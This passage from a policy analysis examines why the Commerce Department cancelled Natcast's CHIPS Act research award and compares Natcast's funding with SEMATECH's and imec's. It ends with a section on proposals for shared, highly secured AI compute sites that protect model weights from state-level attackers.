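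The legal objection was serious, because nothing in the CHIPS Act clearly allowed the Commerce Department to create a corporation. But it probably wasn't the only reason for the cancellation. Commerce later cancelled another large research award without claiming it was illegal, and officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to the NSTC to fit the new administration's priorities.

### How Commerce set up Natcast

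The law required the department to establish the NSTC but didn't name an operator. On 25 April 2023 the department published a strategy paper that called for a new, independent nonprofit to run it. The next day the department asked the public to nominate people for a committee that would choose trustees, who would then form the nonprofit. The department picked the committee's five members that summer.

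After the committee chose the trustees, the department gave them a guidebook, dated 29 September, on how to incorporate. On 19 October 2023 they registered a nonprofit in Delaware as SemiUS, a name they later changed to Natcast. The nonprofit soon signed a first agreement with the department.

The Commerce Department finalised its main agreement with Natcast on 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration. *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* puts the award at up to $6.3 billion over ten years. The release came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that handles chip research money. An earlier award provided another $1.1 billion for advanced packaging. By January 2025, more than 100 organisations had committed to join the NSTC.

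The outgoing officials made the agreement hard to undo. According to Lutnick, the department had to pay Natcast in advance, once a year and whenever it reached certain milestones. Government contracts normally let an agency terminate "for convenience", even if the other side has done nothing wrong. This agreement allowed termination only for certain reasons and under set procedures.

Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, anonymously interviewed five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it from federal agencies. One said that a separate body could follow a long-term research agenda without depending on each year's federal budget. The planners expected Natcast to support itself eventually, because they knew that the CHIPS Act money wouldn't be enough to secure American leadership in chips.

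But the department kept the power to approve or reject certain Natcast projects, so the guaranteed payments were of limited use if it withheld approval. Zhang's sources said that major delays began as soon as the Trump administration took office. One said the department's leaders withheld the approvals that Natcast needed for its research agenda, new research awards, investment fund and three main facilities. This would help explain why Natcast was still months away from its first full research agenda in May 2025.

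### Did Commerce break the law by creating a corporation?

The case against Natcast rests on the Government Corporation Control Act, a 1945 law that bars agencies from creating corporations to act for them unless Congress specifically authorises it. Agencies had been forming corporations under state law to do federal work, which made it harder for Congress to see how they spent federal money.

On 20 August 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows, told Commerce that creating Natcast had violated the Act. The office gave its written reasons on 2 September, eight days after Lutnick's letter, in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025).

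An agency breaks the Act if it establishes or acquires a corporation "to act as an agency" without specific authorisation from Congress.

The office's simplest argument is that Congress hadn't authorised Commerce to form a corporation. Commerce had cited its duty to establish the NSTC as a public-private consortium and a general power to sign contracts, grants and "other transactions", but neither provision mentions creating a corporation. Congress has been more explicit elsewhere, as when it ordered the creation of a nonprofit corporation called the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The CHIPS legislation itself required the Energy Secretary to set up a nonprofit foundation and the Defense Secretary to study the idea of a corporation for chip manufacturing, so Congress had considered corporations in this field. The argument is hard to rebut, because a consortium doesn't have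 to be a new corporation.

It is harder to say whether Commerce "established" Natcast. The trustees signed the papers, and the department had announced that they would act independently of it. The office considered the founders' ties to the agency, how much the agency had helped them, and whether it had shaped the founding documents. It contrasted Natcast with a company that had made a deal with NASA, which it had discussed in a 2000 opinion. Private investors with no connection to NASA had formed that company without the agency's encouragement and had written their own bylaws.

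Commerce, by contrast, had chosen the people who chose Natcast's founders. One founder, whom Lutnick names as Donna Dubinsky, had been a senior adviser to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, which relied on what Commerce had told it, this adviser helped write the strategy paper and choose the selection committee, which then made her a trustee. She apparently worked on the guidebook too, and she signed the articles of incorporation.

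The 249-page guidebook contained a model certificate of incorporation, model bylaws, a sample application for tax-exempt status and more than a dozen internal policies for the trustees to adopt. It also included advice from outside lawyers whom the department had paid. The department described all this as "recommendations only", but it wouldn't pay any of the nonprofit's organisational expenses until the trustees had incorporated. The trustees then adopted bylaws and policies that closely followed the models. The office concluded that Commerce had established Natcast, even though the trustees had incorporated it.

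To decide whether Natcast acted as an agency, the office looked at who had created it, what it was for, where its money came from and how far the government controlled it. Natcast existed to do a job that Congress had given to Commerce, and at first it had no private money. Commerce told the office that any private funding would come from companies that had to contribute as a condition of their CHIPS Act awards. Some of those companies, such as Micron, had promised to make reasonable efforts to take part in the NSTC. But Natcast registered 200 members, and only 19 companies had received manufacturing awards by July 2025, so most members must have joined for other reasons.

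Government control was the weakest part of this argument. Commerce could block some projects, but the office saw no evidence that the department appointed the trustees or set Natcast's policies. The office argued that a lack of control can make matters worse, since Congress in 1945 was worried about corporations spending federal money unsupervised. By this reasoning, either tight or loose control would have counted against Natcast. Once Commerce had founded the corporation to do the department's work with the department's money, making it more independent couldn't have made it legal.

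### The Justice Department's change of mind

The same office had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, but warned that the question was close and the legal risk significant.

That advice drew on a 2006 opinion about the settlement of a timber dispute with Canada. Under the settlement, the US Trade Representative would name a group of private citizens, who would choose the directors of a new charitable foundation. The office had thought this probably didn't amount to establishing the foundation, because the agency's role ended with naming the group and the directors could write their own charter and bylaws. Commerce's selection committee worked in much the same way.

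In 2025 the office withdrew the informal advice and the reasoning behind it. It now said that an agency can't use private citizens to do what the law forbids it to do directly. GAO had taken the same view in 1998. The office also argued that an agency establishes a corporation when the corporation comes into existence, so the directors' freedom to change the bylaws later is irrelevant. It added that the 2006 passage had never settled the point, because the timber foundation clearly wasn't going to act as an agency.

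The opinion warrants caution because it reversed earlier advice after a change of administration and took many of its facts from the department seeking to end the agreement. But Natcast would have been a difficult case even under the 2006 reasoning. The Trade Representative was only going to name the group, whereas Commerce also drafted the bylaws, and one of its own advisers became a founder. The officials who set Natcast up had heard that the risk was significant and went ahead without specific authorisation from Congress.

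### From an illegal corporation to a void agreement

The Office of Legal Counsel said that Natcast's illegal creation could, under certain circumstances, affect the validity of its contracts, but it did not rule that Natcast's agreement was void. Lutnick went further and declared the agreement "void ab initio", meaning it had never had legal force. He reasoned that if the department had no power to create Natcast, it had no power to sign an agreement that put the arrangement into effect.

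He gave this step only a few sentences, but it determined whether the department needed one of the permitted reasons to terminate the agreement. If the agreement was void, its limits on termination were void too.

The office considered whether anyone had relied on its earlier advice. It wrote that the sum involved would ordinarily have made this a concern, but Commerce had told it that Natcast had drawn only $50 million of the $7.4 billion. The office inferred that only Natcast had relied on the advice. It gave that reliance little weight because Natcast's leaders had helped create the organization and presumably knew the risks.

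This overlooked Natcast's partners. GAO found that NY Creates, the nonprofit running the Albany centre, had already hired employees and obtained offices and equipment. Universities and companies had also joined the NSTC expecting it to build what it had promised.

No lawsuit over the cancellation seems to have followed, and no court appears to have ruled on the opinion or on Lutnick's conclusion that the agreement was void. Lutnick reserved the right to take legal action against Natcast, and Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office was examining whether to act over the loss of the state's facility, according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Natcast would have struggled to pay for a case, since virtually all its money came from the department.

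### Favouritism and lost accountability

Lutnick also accused his predecessors of giving Natcast to their friends. He objected to three of the five selection committee members: Jason Matheny, who had held posts in the Biden White House; Don Rosenberg, who was a partner in a venture capital firm whose companies had received at least $117 million in federal grants; and Brenda Wilkerson, who described herself as an advocate for social justice in technology. He added that most of Natcast's executives had worked for the Department of Commerce or served on its Industrial Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts on chip research. His letter says the same of "many" trustees, while the department's press release says "a few".

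In that release, he called Natcast a "slush fund that did nothing but line the pockets of Biden loyalists". The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser* quotes him calling it a "left-wing created fake department".

There is good evidence that Natcast's leaders were close to the Commerce Department. Its chief executive and board chair had both sat on the advisory committee, and the department had used the committee's comments in its strategy paper. Dubinsky's several roles would raise questions under any administration. But people who had advised the government on chip research were natural candidates to run a chip research centre, and neither the letter nor the press release identifies an improper payment. GAO later reported that Commerce had recovered most of the money it had paid, and that the rest had gone to third parties for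 expenses such as leases.

The complaint about accountability has more substance. A private board was to direct billions of dollars for ten years, and a newly elected administration could do little to stop it. One of Zhang's sources said members of both administrations thought the department had too little control. A former trustee thought it had too much, because it could veto any of Natcast's programmes. Both complaints may be fair, since the department had strong powers to block Natcast's work but little power to direct it.

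Natcast said little publicly in its own defence and did not answer repeated requests for comment from Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site. The former officials who spoke to Zhang mostly defended the idea of a lasting institution, though one conceded that spending the money quickly and leaving the rest to industry was also a legitimate choice.

### What the cancellation cost

Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, says Natcast had about two weeks' notice, whereas federal programmes usually end with a long wind-down. Natcast stopped operating in September 2025 and laid off its staff, although Zhang reported in November that a few people remained to close it down.

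The $825 million award for the Albany centre ended, along with all the preliminary awards. These included one for the Arizona prototyping plant, for which Natcast had already paid a large design team, and $11.5 million for seven organisations to train chip workers. A spokesperson for Arizona State University compared the planned plant to a new national laboratory and said it depended on federal support.

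In its August 2026 audit, GAO calculated that Commerce had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, out of the $11 billion Congress had provided for the NSTC and three related programmes. Natcast's award made up about 95% of the cancelled amount. Most of the remainder was a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit that was setting up an institute for digital twins, which are computer models of real production lines.

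In December 2025, Commerce used a termination-for-convenience clause to cancel the award to the digital-twin institute, which had more than 100 members. Officials told GAO that the institute didn't fit the administration's priorities. In a letter that month, Lofgren and Stevens (2025), Democrats on the House science committee, asked whether anyone had analysed the risks first, including the risk to NIST's reputation. This suggests that Natcast might have lost its award even if Congress had authorised it, although Commerce would have needed different grounds.

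Commerce also awarded three organisations $100 million each for advanced packaging research, then began reconsidering the awards in May 2025. One recipient kept completing its milestones without payment until it stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another of the three awards that April, before paying anything.

GAO put the closeout costs of Natcast's award at $64.1 million, more than the $50 million Natcast had supposedly drawn, perhaps because the two figures cover different agreements. By GAO's count, Commerce had spent only about $507 million of the $11 billion, including $347 million on research inside NIST. Of the 65 internal projects, 64 were still running and one was complete. Research in the government's own laboratories survived the change of administration much better than the bodies it had funded for companies to share.

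The change of approach also meant losing at least two years of planning time, according to GAO. Commerce may have lost some goodwill as well. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years working with the department on Natcast, and that many would probably not take part in whatever came next.

GAO criticised Commerce for dismantling the programmes without a detailed plan for meeting the requirements Congress had set. GAO did not judge whether Natcast was legal. It recommended that Commerce write plans and timelines for the NSTC, the packaging programme and the Industrial Advisory Committee, which Commerce had allowed to lapse. Commerce agreed to all three recommendations.

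### Money for individual companies

On 24 September 2025, a month after Lutnick's letter, NIST invited proposals for chip research under a solicitation open until September 2029. According to the law firm Covington, applicants first send a short paper describing their project, and NIST invites a full proposal if it thinks the project has technical merit and serves national and economic security. The priorities include new ways of printing and packaging chips, as well as uses of chip research in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

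The department may ask for something in return, such as shares in the company, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), licences to its inventions, or a portion of its revenue. In a webinar that Zhang reported on, NIST staff called this a "venture capital-style approach" and strongly recommended that every applicant propose a financial return for taxpayers. They also said proposals should ask for at least $10 million.

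The first three research awards under the new approach, totalling $900 million, all gave the government shares. One went to xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV lithography, the technology that Natcast's Albany centre was meant to offer its members. Commerce chose xLight through a separate call for applications. More awards followed in the autumn. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports that four firms will each do their own research on power semiconductors, chips that control electric power. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026), both released in November, cover final awards to two quantum computing companies.

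| Recipient | Final award | Purpose | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million | Light source for EUV lithography | May–June |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | AI for finding new chip-making materials | May–June |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments | May–June |
| Four power-chip firms | Up to $389 million | Power devices, modules and materials | October |
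| Atom Computing | Up to $100 million | Quantum computing | November |
| Diraq | Up to $38 million | Quantum computing | November |

These awards total about $1.4 billion. By the end of July, Commerce had also announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing and $874 million for the computing hardware supply chain. Those sums may include some of the autumn's final awards.

Several of the recipients are young companies, so the new approach does support smaller firms. But each award pays for the recipient's own project. A company that wants to test a new material on another company's production line gains nothing from a rival's award unless the rival gives it access.

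GAO found that Commerce hadn't explained how the awards it had announced by July fitted the four programmes that Congress required. Commerce calls the solicitation its main way of making awards for the NSTC and two of the related programmes, but GAO noted that Commerce didn't say in the original version that it was seeking projects for any of them.

### An NSTC without a separate operator

The Commerce Department re-established the NSTC in April 2026 and put NIST's CHIPS Research and Development Office in charge of it. The department now runs the centre itself, which avoids the legal objection to Natcast.

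NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026) is short and closely follows the wording of the law. The members are the recipients of the office's awards, federal agencies with an interest in chips, and any other organisations the office invites. The charter sets no membership fees and describes no way to apply. Members can offer their views on research priorities, but the office makes the decisions. The charter creates no legal rights and commits no money, and a NIST official can change it at any time by notifying the members.

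Natcast's members had no vote either, but small companies could join for a modest fee. Under the charter, small companies must win an award or receive an invitation to join.

The charter also provides for the investment fund that the law requires. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), the amended solicitation of 20 April, adds government investments in companies to the types of funding available. A company doesn't have to spend such an investment on a particular research project. Companies can apply only if the office invites them, according to the official text as reproduced by the grants website Granted AI. The law firm DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026) says the changes give the agency more discretion over what it funds.

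Commerce was still far from meeting the law's requirements for the NSTC. In May 2026, officials told GAO that they hadn't contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which must be involved. They had also set up the investment fund without consulting the private sector, although the law calls for a partnership, and had no timeline for consulting it.

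### Commerce's case for the new approach

Commerce argues that Congress gave the job to the department, so officials who answer to the president and Congress should decide how to spend the money. The department also expects to move faster than Natcast. Deputy Secretary Paul Dabbar said the solicitation would let it work on "a business-like timeline" and use all the money Congress had provided. Natcast's plans called for years of building before members could use all its facilities.

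Taking shares could also earn taxpayers a return. In August 2025, Commerce received a stake in Intel worth $8.9 billion in exchange for changes to Intel's existing manufacturing award. By July 2026, the shares were worth about $44.6 billion. But a gain from one large, established company is weak evidence of how investments in early research will turn out.

Senators from both parties raised doubts about such deals in March 2026, when they questioned Arvind Raman, the nominee to lead NIST. Zhang (2026), in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*, reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, worried that the deals tie up public money with no guaranteed return. Cruz also asked whether the government might be pressured to put in more money when a company did badly. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, asked in *Democratic Questions for the Record* (Senate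 Commerce Committee, 2026) whether Raman would reverse the policy if companies refused to give up shares. He replied that it was too early to commit to anything.

Asking for a financial return may also push the programme toward the wrong research. The best reason to subsidise research is that it benefits others besides the company doing it. A shareholder, however, gains most when the company keeps the benefits, and private investors are already willing to fund research where it can. Two former Commerce officials told Zhang in 2025 that they expected Lutnick to speed up companies' product development in exchange for shares, at the expense of riskier, more exploratory research. The awards so far don't entirely fit this prediction, since quantum computing is risky and far from most commercial uses. Wanting a return could still make the government reluctant to insist that companies share their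 results.

### Is there still a shared facility for smaller firms?

As of December 2026, Commerce has announced no replacement for the facilities that Natcast planned. The charter commits the NSTC to prototyping but doesn't mention a shared plant, a design service or a right to use anyone's machines. The solicitation accepts prototyping proposals, so a university or nonprofit could still apply for money to build a plant and open it to others.

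The $10 million minimum makes the solicitation a poor fit for a firm that needs only a few test wafers. IFP expected a chip start-up with 50 employees to spend about that much in its first year. NIST has made 17 smaller chip-related grants, totalling about $4.8 million, or roughly $280,000 each, through a separate small-business programme. In May 2026 it hadn't decided whether to offer the winners further funding.

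Some shared facilities still exist outside the NSTC. The Albany complex existed long before Natcast, and New York State has committed $1 billion to expand it. Officials there said the EUV centre would go ahead, according to the report on MEXC, but it wasn't clear who would replace the federal money. In October 2026, Commerce awarded $24 million to a regional hub led by SMU, a university in Dallas, for chip infrastructure, training and start-ups in north Texas and southern Oklahoma. That is about 3% of what Natcast had awarded to the Albany centre.

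## Why did SEMATECH's public funding last longer than Natcast's?

SEMATECH received federal money for nine fiscal years and then chose to give it up. Natcast stopped operating less than two years after its incorporation. Natcast's funding was safer on paper, because it had a ten-year agreement, payment in advance and strict limits on termination, while SEMATECH had to ask Congress for money every year.

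Natcast's weak legal footing made its award easier to cancel, but probably wasn't why the Commerce Department wanted to cancel it. The more important difference seems to be that SEMATECH had several backers with a stake in it, while Natcast depended almost entirely on the Commerce Department. SEMATECH's members paid half its costs from the start, and Congress had ordered the Pentagon to support it, so an administration that wanted to cut the subsidy had to overcome both the member companies and Congress.

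### Asking Congress every year

In December 1987, Congress passed a law stating that the Secretary of Defense "shall make grants" to SEMATECH (U.S. Code, *Semiconductor Research*, 2015). The law reserved $100 million of the Pentagon's 1988 research budget for these grants but set no amount for later years.

The Pentagon paid SEMATECH the first $100 million in May 1988, when the member companies had already put in $40 million. The Pentagon expected to pay the same amount each year for four more years, after which the companies would cover the whole cost, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988). According to GAO, SEMATECH's accountant had to certify how much the members had contributed before each federal payment.

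The Pentagon was also the only agency that could afford to fund SEMATECH. The Commerce Department had asked for $20 million in fiscal 1989 for its new industrial technology programme and received nothing.

In November 1989, Bush administration officials reportedly wanted to cut SEMATECH's funding drastically or end it. Jeff Bingaman, the Democratic chair of a Senate subcommittee on the defence industry, raised the reports at a hearing. The president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, replied that he knew of no such plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Try to Cut Sematech Funding, Adviser Says*. But he refused to support a federal advisory committee's proposal to give SEMATECH another $100 million a year, half of it public. He said the government didn't have the money to rescue the industry by "brute force".

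SEMATECH faced a harder test when the original five years ran out. In December 1991 it published a glowing account of its achievements and a plan to spend $1 billion over the next five years. The Los Angeles Times' *High Technology* column described this as an effort to build support for more federal money. But DARPA, which oversaw the grants, told GAO that it would give SEMATECH $80 million in fiscal 1993 and then make it compete with companies and universities for later funding. DARPA considered SEMATECH a tremendous success, but thought that a consortium led by industry should mainly be industry's responsibility.

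GAO asked the 12 members whether they would make up the missing $20 million, and ten were unwilling. Texas Instruments said it would have to take the money from other work, such as developing new products. The members had an obvious reason to refuse while Congress was deciding, and their later behaviour suggests they could have paid. By 1997, private money alone covered a budget of about $160 million, according to Ham and colleagues, although some of it came from new foreign participants.

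Congress gave SEMATECH more money than DARPA had planned to. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1995) puts the grants at about $100 million a year through fiscal 1993 and about $90 million in each of the next two years. SEMATECH had to ask for money often, but it could appeal to Congress when DARPA lost interest.

SEMATECH also used members' dues to make its case, paying for a Washington office and other public relations. The government refused to match this spending, which rose from $73,000 in 1989 to $732,000 in 1991, according to GAO. SEMATECH had local support too. J.J. Pickle, a Texas Democrat and one of its sponsors in Congress, said the project would lift morale in an area hurt by low oil prices.

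William Spencer, SEMATECH's former chief executive, counted stable funding among the conditions for its success, though he thought attracting the best people mattered most. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, he stresses that SEMATECH's money appeared in the president's budget each year, and says there would otherwise have been budget battles inside each agency. This is plausible, because DARPA's managers had plenty of other projects that could have used $100 million. But being in the president's budget only helps if the administration wants to pay. When DARPA planned to spend less, Congress kept the money coming.

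### When did the subsidy end?

On 15 July 1994, SEMATECH's board voted to change the consortium's relationship with the government. In a vague statement, the consortium promised "a new model" of cooperation and a smaller role for SEMATECH. A spokesman said any change in funding would take at least two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sematech May Begin Phasing Out $90 Million in Federal Funding*.

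The House had already approved $90 million for SEMATECH for the following year, so Congress wasn't about to cut it off. But the board was under some pressure to give up the money. A month earlier, Arati Prabhakar, the government's former chief liaison to the consortium, had said it needed an "exit strategy". Irwin and Klenow cite reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that federal funding would end after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. Ham and colleagues add that Congress was becoming more sceptical of aid to particular industries. SEMATECH chose to give up the subsidy, but it may not have been able to keep it much longer.

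SEMATECH's public funding ended in fiscal 1996, though it may have spent some of the money later. Its last appropriation was $50 million in a supplementary defence bill late in that fiscal year, according to its final report to the Pentagon (SEMATECH, 1997). Some accounts give fiscal 1997 instead, probably because SEMATECH had announced that it wouldn't seek government money after 31 December 1996, which was three months into fiscal 1997.

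The same report puts the federal total at $848 million, compared with $863 million from the members. GAO's rounded figures add up to a similar federal total of $830 million, based on six years at $100 million, two at $90 million and a final $50 million.

Giving up the subsidy changed SEMATECH's purpose. In 1993 its stated mission was to keep the United States first in the world chip industry, but by February 1996 the mission was to create "shared competitive advantage" for its members. The final report says SEMATECH had never objected to non-members benefiting from its work, which overlooks the year's head start that members once had on new machines. As a private body, SEMATECH would now have to put its members' advantage first. It kept the use of equipment bought with both public and private money, and GAO would no longer audit it. SEMATECH had survived without public funding, but outsiders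 had less reason to expect to benefit from its work.

### Two ways of paying for a consortium

The table compares SEMATECH's arrangements with Natcast's.

| Feature | SEMATECH | Natcast |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Chip companies, four months before Congress authorised grants | Trustees chosen by a committee that Commerce had picked |
| What Congress authorised | Pentagon grants to SEMATECH by name | A public-private consortium, with no named operator |
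| Private money at the start | About half the budget | Almost none |
| Federal payments | Yearly appropriations that matched members' contributions | Advance payments, yearly and at milestones, from money Congress provided in 2022 |
| How federal support could end | Congress could stop appropriating money | Commerce could terminate only for certain reasons and under set procedures |
| Likely objectors to closure | Large chip makers paying up to $15 million a year, equipment suppliers, Texas | About 200 members paying modest fees, partners in three states |

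SEMATECH's members committed for four years, while the government committed money one year at a time. Natcast's agreement bound the government for ten years and charged members an annual fee. Natcast's planners wanted to protect its research from yearly budget politics, and in one sense they did, because Congress had already provided the money. But this also let Commerce stop paying without a vote in Congress.

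The NSTC's low fees let small firms join, but they also meant that the largest companies had little to lose when it closed. A company that had paid SEMATECH $15 million a year and lent it two dozen engineers had much more reason to lobby Congress to keep funding it.

### Why was Natcast easier to cancel?

Companies created SEMATECH themselves, so no agency could be accused of setting up a corporation without permission, as Commerce was with Natcast. The Justice Department's opinion on Natcast gave Commerce a way around the limits on termination.

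That explains how Commerce cancelled the award better than it explains why. Commerce also ended its $285 million award for a digital-twin institute, although nobody had claimed that award was illegal. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a nonprofit that chip companies had founded in 1982, ran the institute. According to GAO, SRC had chosen a board, hired staff and issued three calls for projects. It planned seven regional hubs and a national online platform.

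Less than four months after Lutnick's letter to Natcast, Commerce terminated SRC's award for convenience because it didn't fit the administration's priorities. Commerce had paid out $17.3 million by then. The institute closed in February 2026, and the loss of this one federal award led SRC, a nonprofit more than 40 years old, to lay off more than two-thirds of its employees.

The law requires Commerce to establish an NSTC but only allows it to set up digital-twin and similar manufacturing institutes. In practice, that requirement preserved the idea of an NSTC but didn't protect Natcast, the organisation running it.

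Timing is another possible explanation, although CHIPS Act manufacturing awards with similar timing fared much better. Commerce signed its main agreement with Natcast four days before the change of government and made the digital-twin award the same month. New officials had played no part in either decision and may have seen both as attempts to limit their choices. Commerce had also signed most of its manufacturing awards in the Biden administration's last months, but GAO reports no cancellations among the 19 companies that held such awards in July 2025. Commerce renegotiated many of these awards instead, taking shares in Intel and removing requirements such as help with employees' childcare.

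The manufacturers differed from Natcast in several ways that could explain this. They were paying for part of their plants themselves, they could offer the government shares, and their factories would give officials visible results fairly soon. Because they had all of these advantages, it's hard to tell which mattered most.

The new administration's aims probably mattered a great deal. Zhang's sources said Lutnick wanted to spend Natcast's money on projects that would produce results before Trump's term ended, instead of building an institution to work on the industry's long-term problems. If they were right, Natcast's funding would have been at risk even if Natcast had been perfectly legal. Natcast also had few defenders left inside the government. One former official said almost everyone at Commerce who had overseen the NSTC left in 2025, before Lutnick's letter.

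Natcast might have been harder to close if it had finished a facility. SEMATECH opened its fab in November 1988, 15 months after it was incorporated and two months before Ronald Reagan left office. Natcast was also 15 months old when Trump returned to office, but it had no comparable plant, and its California design centre had little more than a location.

The comparison is unfair to Natcast, because Texas had given SEMATECH a warehouse to convert and SEMATECH's fab was far simpler than a modern one. If Zhang's source is right about the delayed approvals, the new administration was also partly responsible for Natcast's lack of facilities.

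SEMATECH also didn't face a change of party in the White House as early as Natcast did. The first new president after its founding, George H.W. Bush, was a Republican like Reagan. By the time Bill Clinton took office in 1993, SEMATECH was more than five years old and American chip makers had regained much of their market share. SEMATECH could claim some credit for that recovery, whether or not it deserved it.

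Whatever the reason for the cancellation, Natcast closed within weeks because it depended on a single funder for virtually all its income. SEMATECH would have lost only half its income if Congress had abruptly stopped funding it in 1989. It would have had to shrink, as it did after 1996, and some members might have left, but the rest could have carried on.

The best explanation is therefore that Commerce's new leaders wanted to spend the money differently, and Natcast had no other funding and few allies with enough at stake to stop them. The legal defect let them act quickly. The late signing and unfinished buildings also hurt Natcast, but there's less evidence that either was decisive.

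### Imec's slower route to private money

The Belgian research centre imec has lasted despite starting with little or no private money. According to Zhang, it began in 1984 with full government funding, and by 2024 industry supplied 75% of its budget. IFP's figures suggest that most of the shift took about 20 years.

Imec moved from mostly public to mostly company funding by getting chip companies from around the world to pay for research they could share. A former Commerce official told Zhang that nearly every major company takes part because imec is where such precompetitive research gets done. Imec's early public funding had given it expertise and equipment to offer these companies before it came to depend on their money. It was also open to foreign firms, whereas SEMATECH admitted only US firms until the mid-1990s. There seems to be no public fee schedule for imec's research programmes,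 so its charges can't be compared with SEMATECH's dues or Natcast's fees.

Natcast's planners hoped it would eventually support itself too, and some cited imec as a model. But imec took about eight years to get half its budget from elsewhere. On that schedule, Natcast would have needed heavy federal support until about 2031, through at least two presidential elections.

Even then, imec still relied on public money. Its annual budget is about $1 billion, so the publicly funded quarter is about $250 million a year, roughly what SEMATECH's $100 million a year in the late 1980s would be worth today. SEMATECH's subsidy stopped after nine years, whereas imec still receives one after 40.

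Three cases are too few to show which feature of a funding design makes it last. The bodies worked in different decades, under different governments and on very different budgets, and Natcast's weaknesses all appeared together. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations. Imec's history shows that a research centre can last without much private money at the start if its government is patient. Natcast's history shows that a long agreement with generous terms isn't enough to make funding last, and the digital-twin institute's history shows that sound legal footing isn't enough either.

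The two cases can't show that SEMATECH's design would have saved Natcast. If chip companies had founded Natcast and paid half its costs, the Commerce Department might still have withdrawn its half in 2025. Natcast would probably have survived, but its members would have had to cover all its costs, and they might have had little interest in keeping it open to small firms.

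## How far does shared secure AI compute resemble a shared chip facility?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a government-backed site where several smaller AI developers could train models behind shared defences. Some proposals describe highly secured sites but don't specify who could use them. Other projects share security methods and leave each developer to build its own site. The government shares computing mostly with scientists.

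Shared secure AI compute resembles the chip industry's precedents much more closely when developers share methods than when they share a site. Rival developers who work out together how to protect a model are doing much the same thing as SEMATECH's members did. A secured site that developers use but someone else runs is closer to Natcast's planned plants, or to MOSIS, the service that put many designers' chips on one wafer, than to SEMATECH.

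### What the highest security level demands

Most of these proposals use a scale that RAND published in its 2024 report on model weights. Each of its five levels describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, Level 2 against professionals looking for easy targets, and Level 3 against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 (SL5) their top-priority ones. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 methods of attack.

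SL5 security goes far beyond ordinary commercial practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The design cuts the developer's whole network off from the outside world. The model weights stay in "enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building, and the link out of an enclave is physically too slow to carry a model away. Engineers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program has to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs.

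The task force wants developers to be able to train models under these conditions by 2028 or 2029. A site for inference, which means running an already trained model, is easier to build. RAND concludes in its August 2026 report on such sites that proven technology is good enough to start now. But it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their software is fixed and their connections are limited. A developer training a new model changes the software all the time.

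### Who has proposed a secured site?

The fullest American proposal is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by IFP and written by Nevo, who was also lead author on RAND's 2024 report. It calls for the Defense or Energy Department to begin with small pilot sites for inference. These would test equipment, train staff, and house models found after training to need much better protection. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and run through partnerships like those that operate the Energy Department's national laboratories.

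Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, which appears to be the only published figure for such a programme. The essay doesn't explain which developers could use the sites, what they would pay, or how they would divide the machines.

Others have proposed a single national or international project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies jointly carry out the largest training runs, with access to advanced chips as a reason to join. Such a project would replace competing developers with a single one, whereas a shared site would support competition between them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

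Companies that can afford their own sites have instead asked for help building them. Anthropic wants faster permits, quicker connections to the power grid and the option to build on federal land. IFP has proposed "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits and help with finance, alongside a security partnership with industry. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, published by rebuilding.tech, proposes that public and private investors share the cost of electricity infrastructure in these zones. These measures would make large data centres cheaper to build, but a small developer would still have to build one or rent space in somebody else's.

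Little has been published opposing shared secure compute for small developers, presumably because there is so little to oppose. The nearest objections are to government involvement in AI security generally. The main ones, set out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), are that the leading developers have the money and skill to protect themselves, and that strict rules could slow American companies while Chinese competitors catch up. Neither objection has much force against a voluntary site for companies that can't afford to protect themselves.

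None of these proposals seems to cite SEMATECH or the NSTC. Nevo's model is the national laboratories. Mitch and colleagues looked at security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Leading AI companies have suggested a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

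### The computing that government already shares

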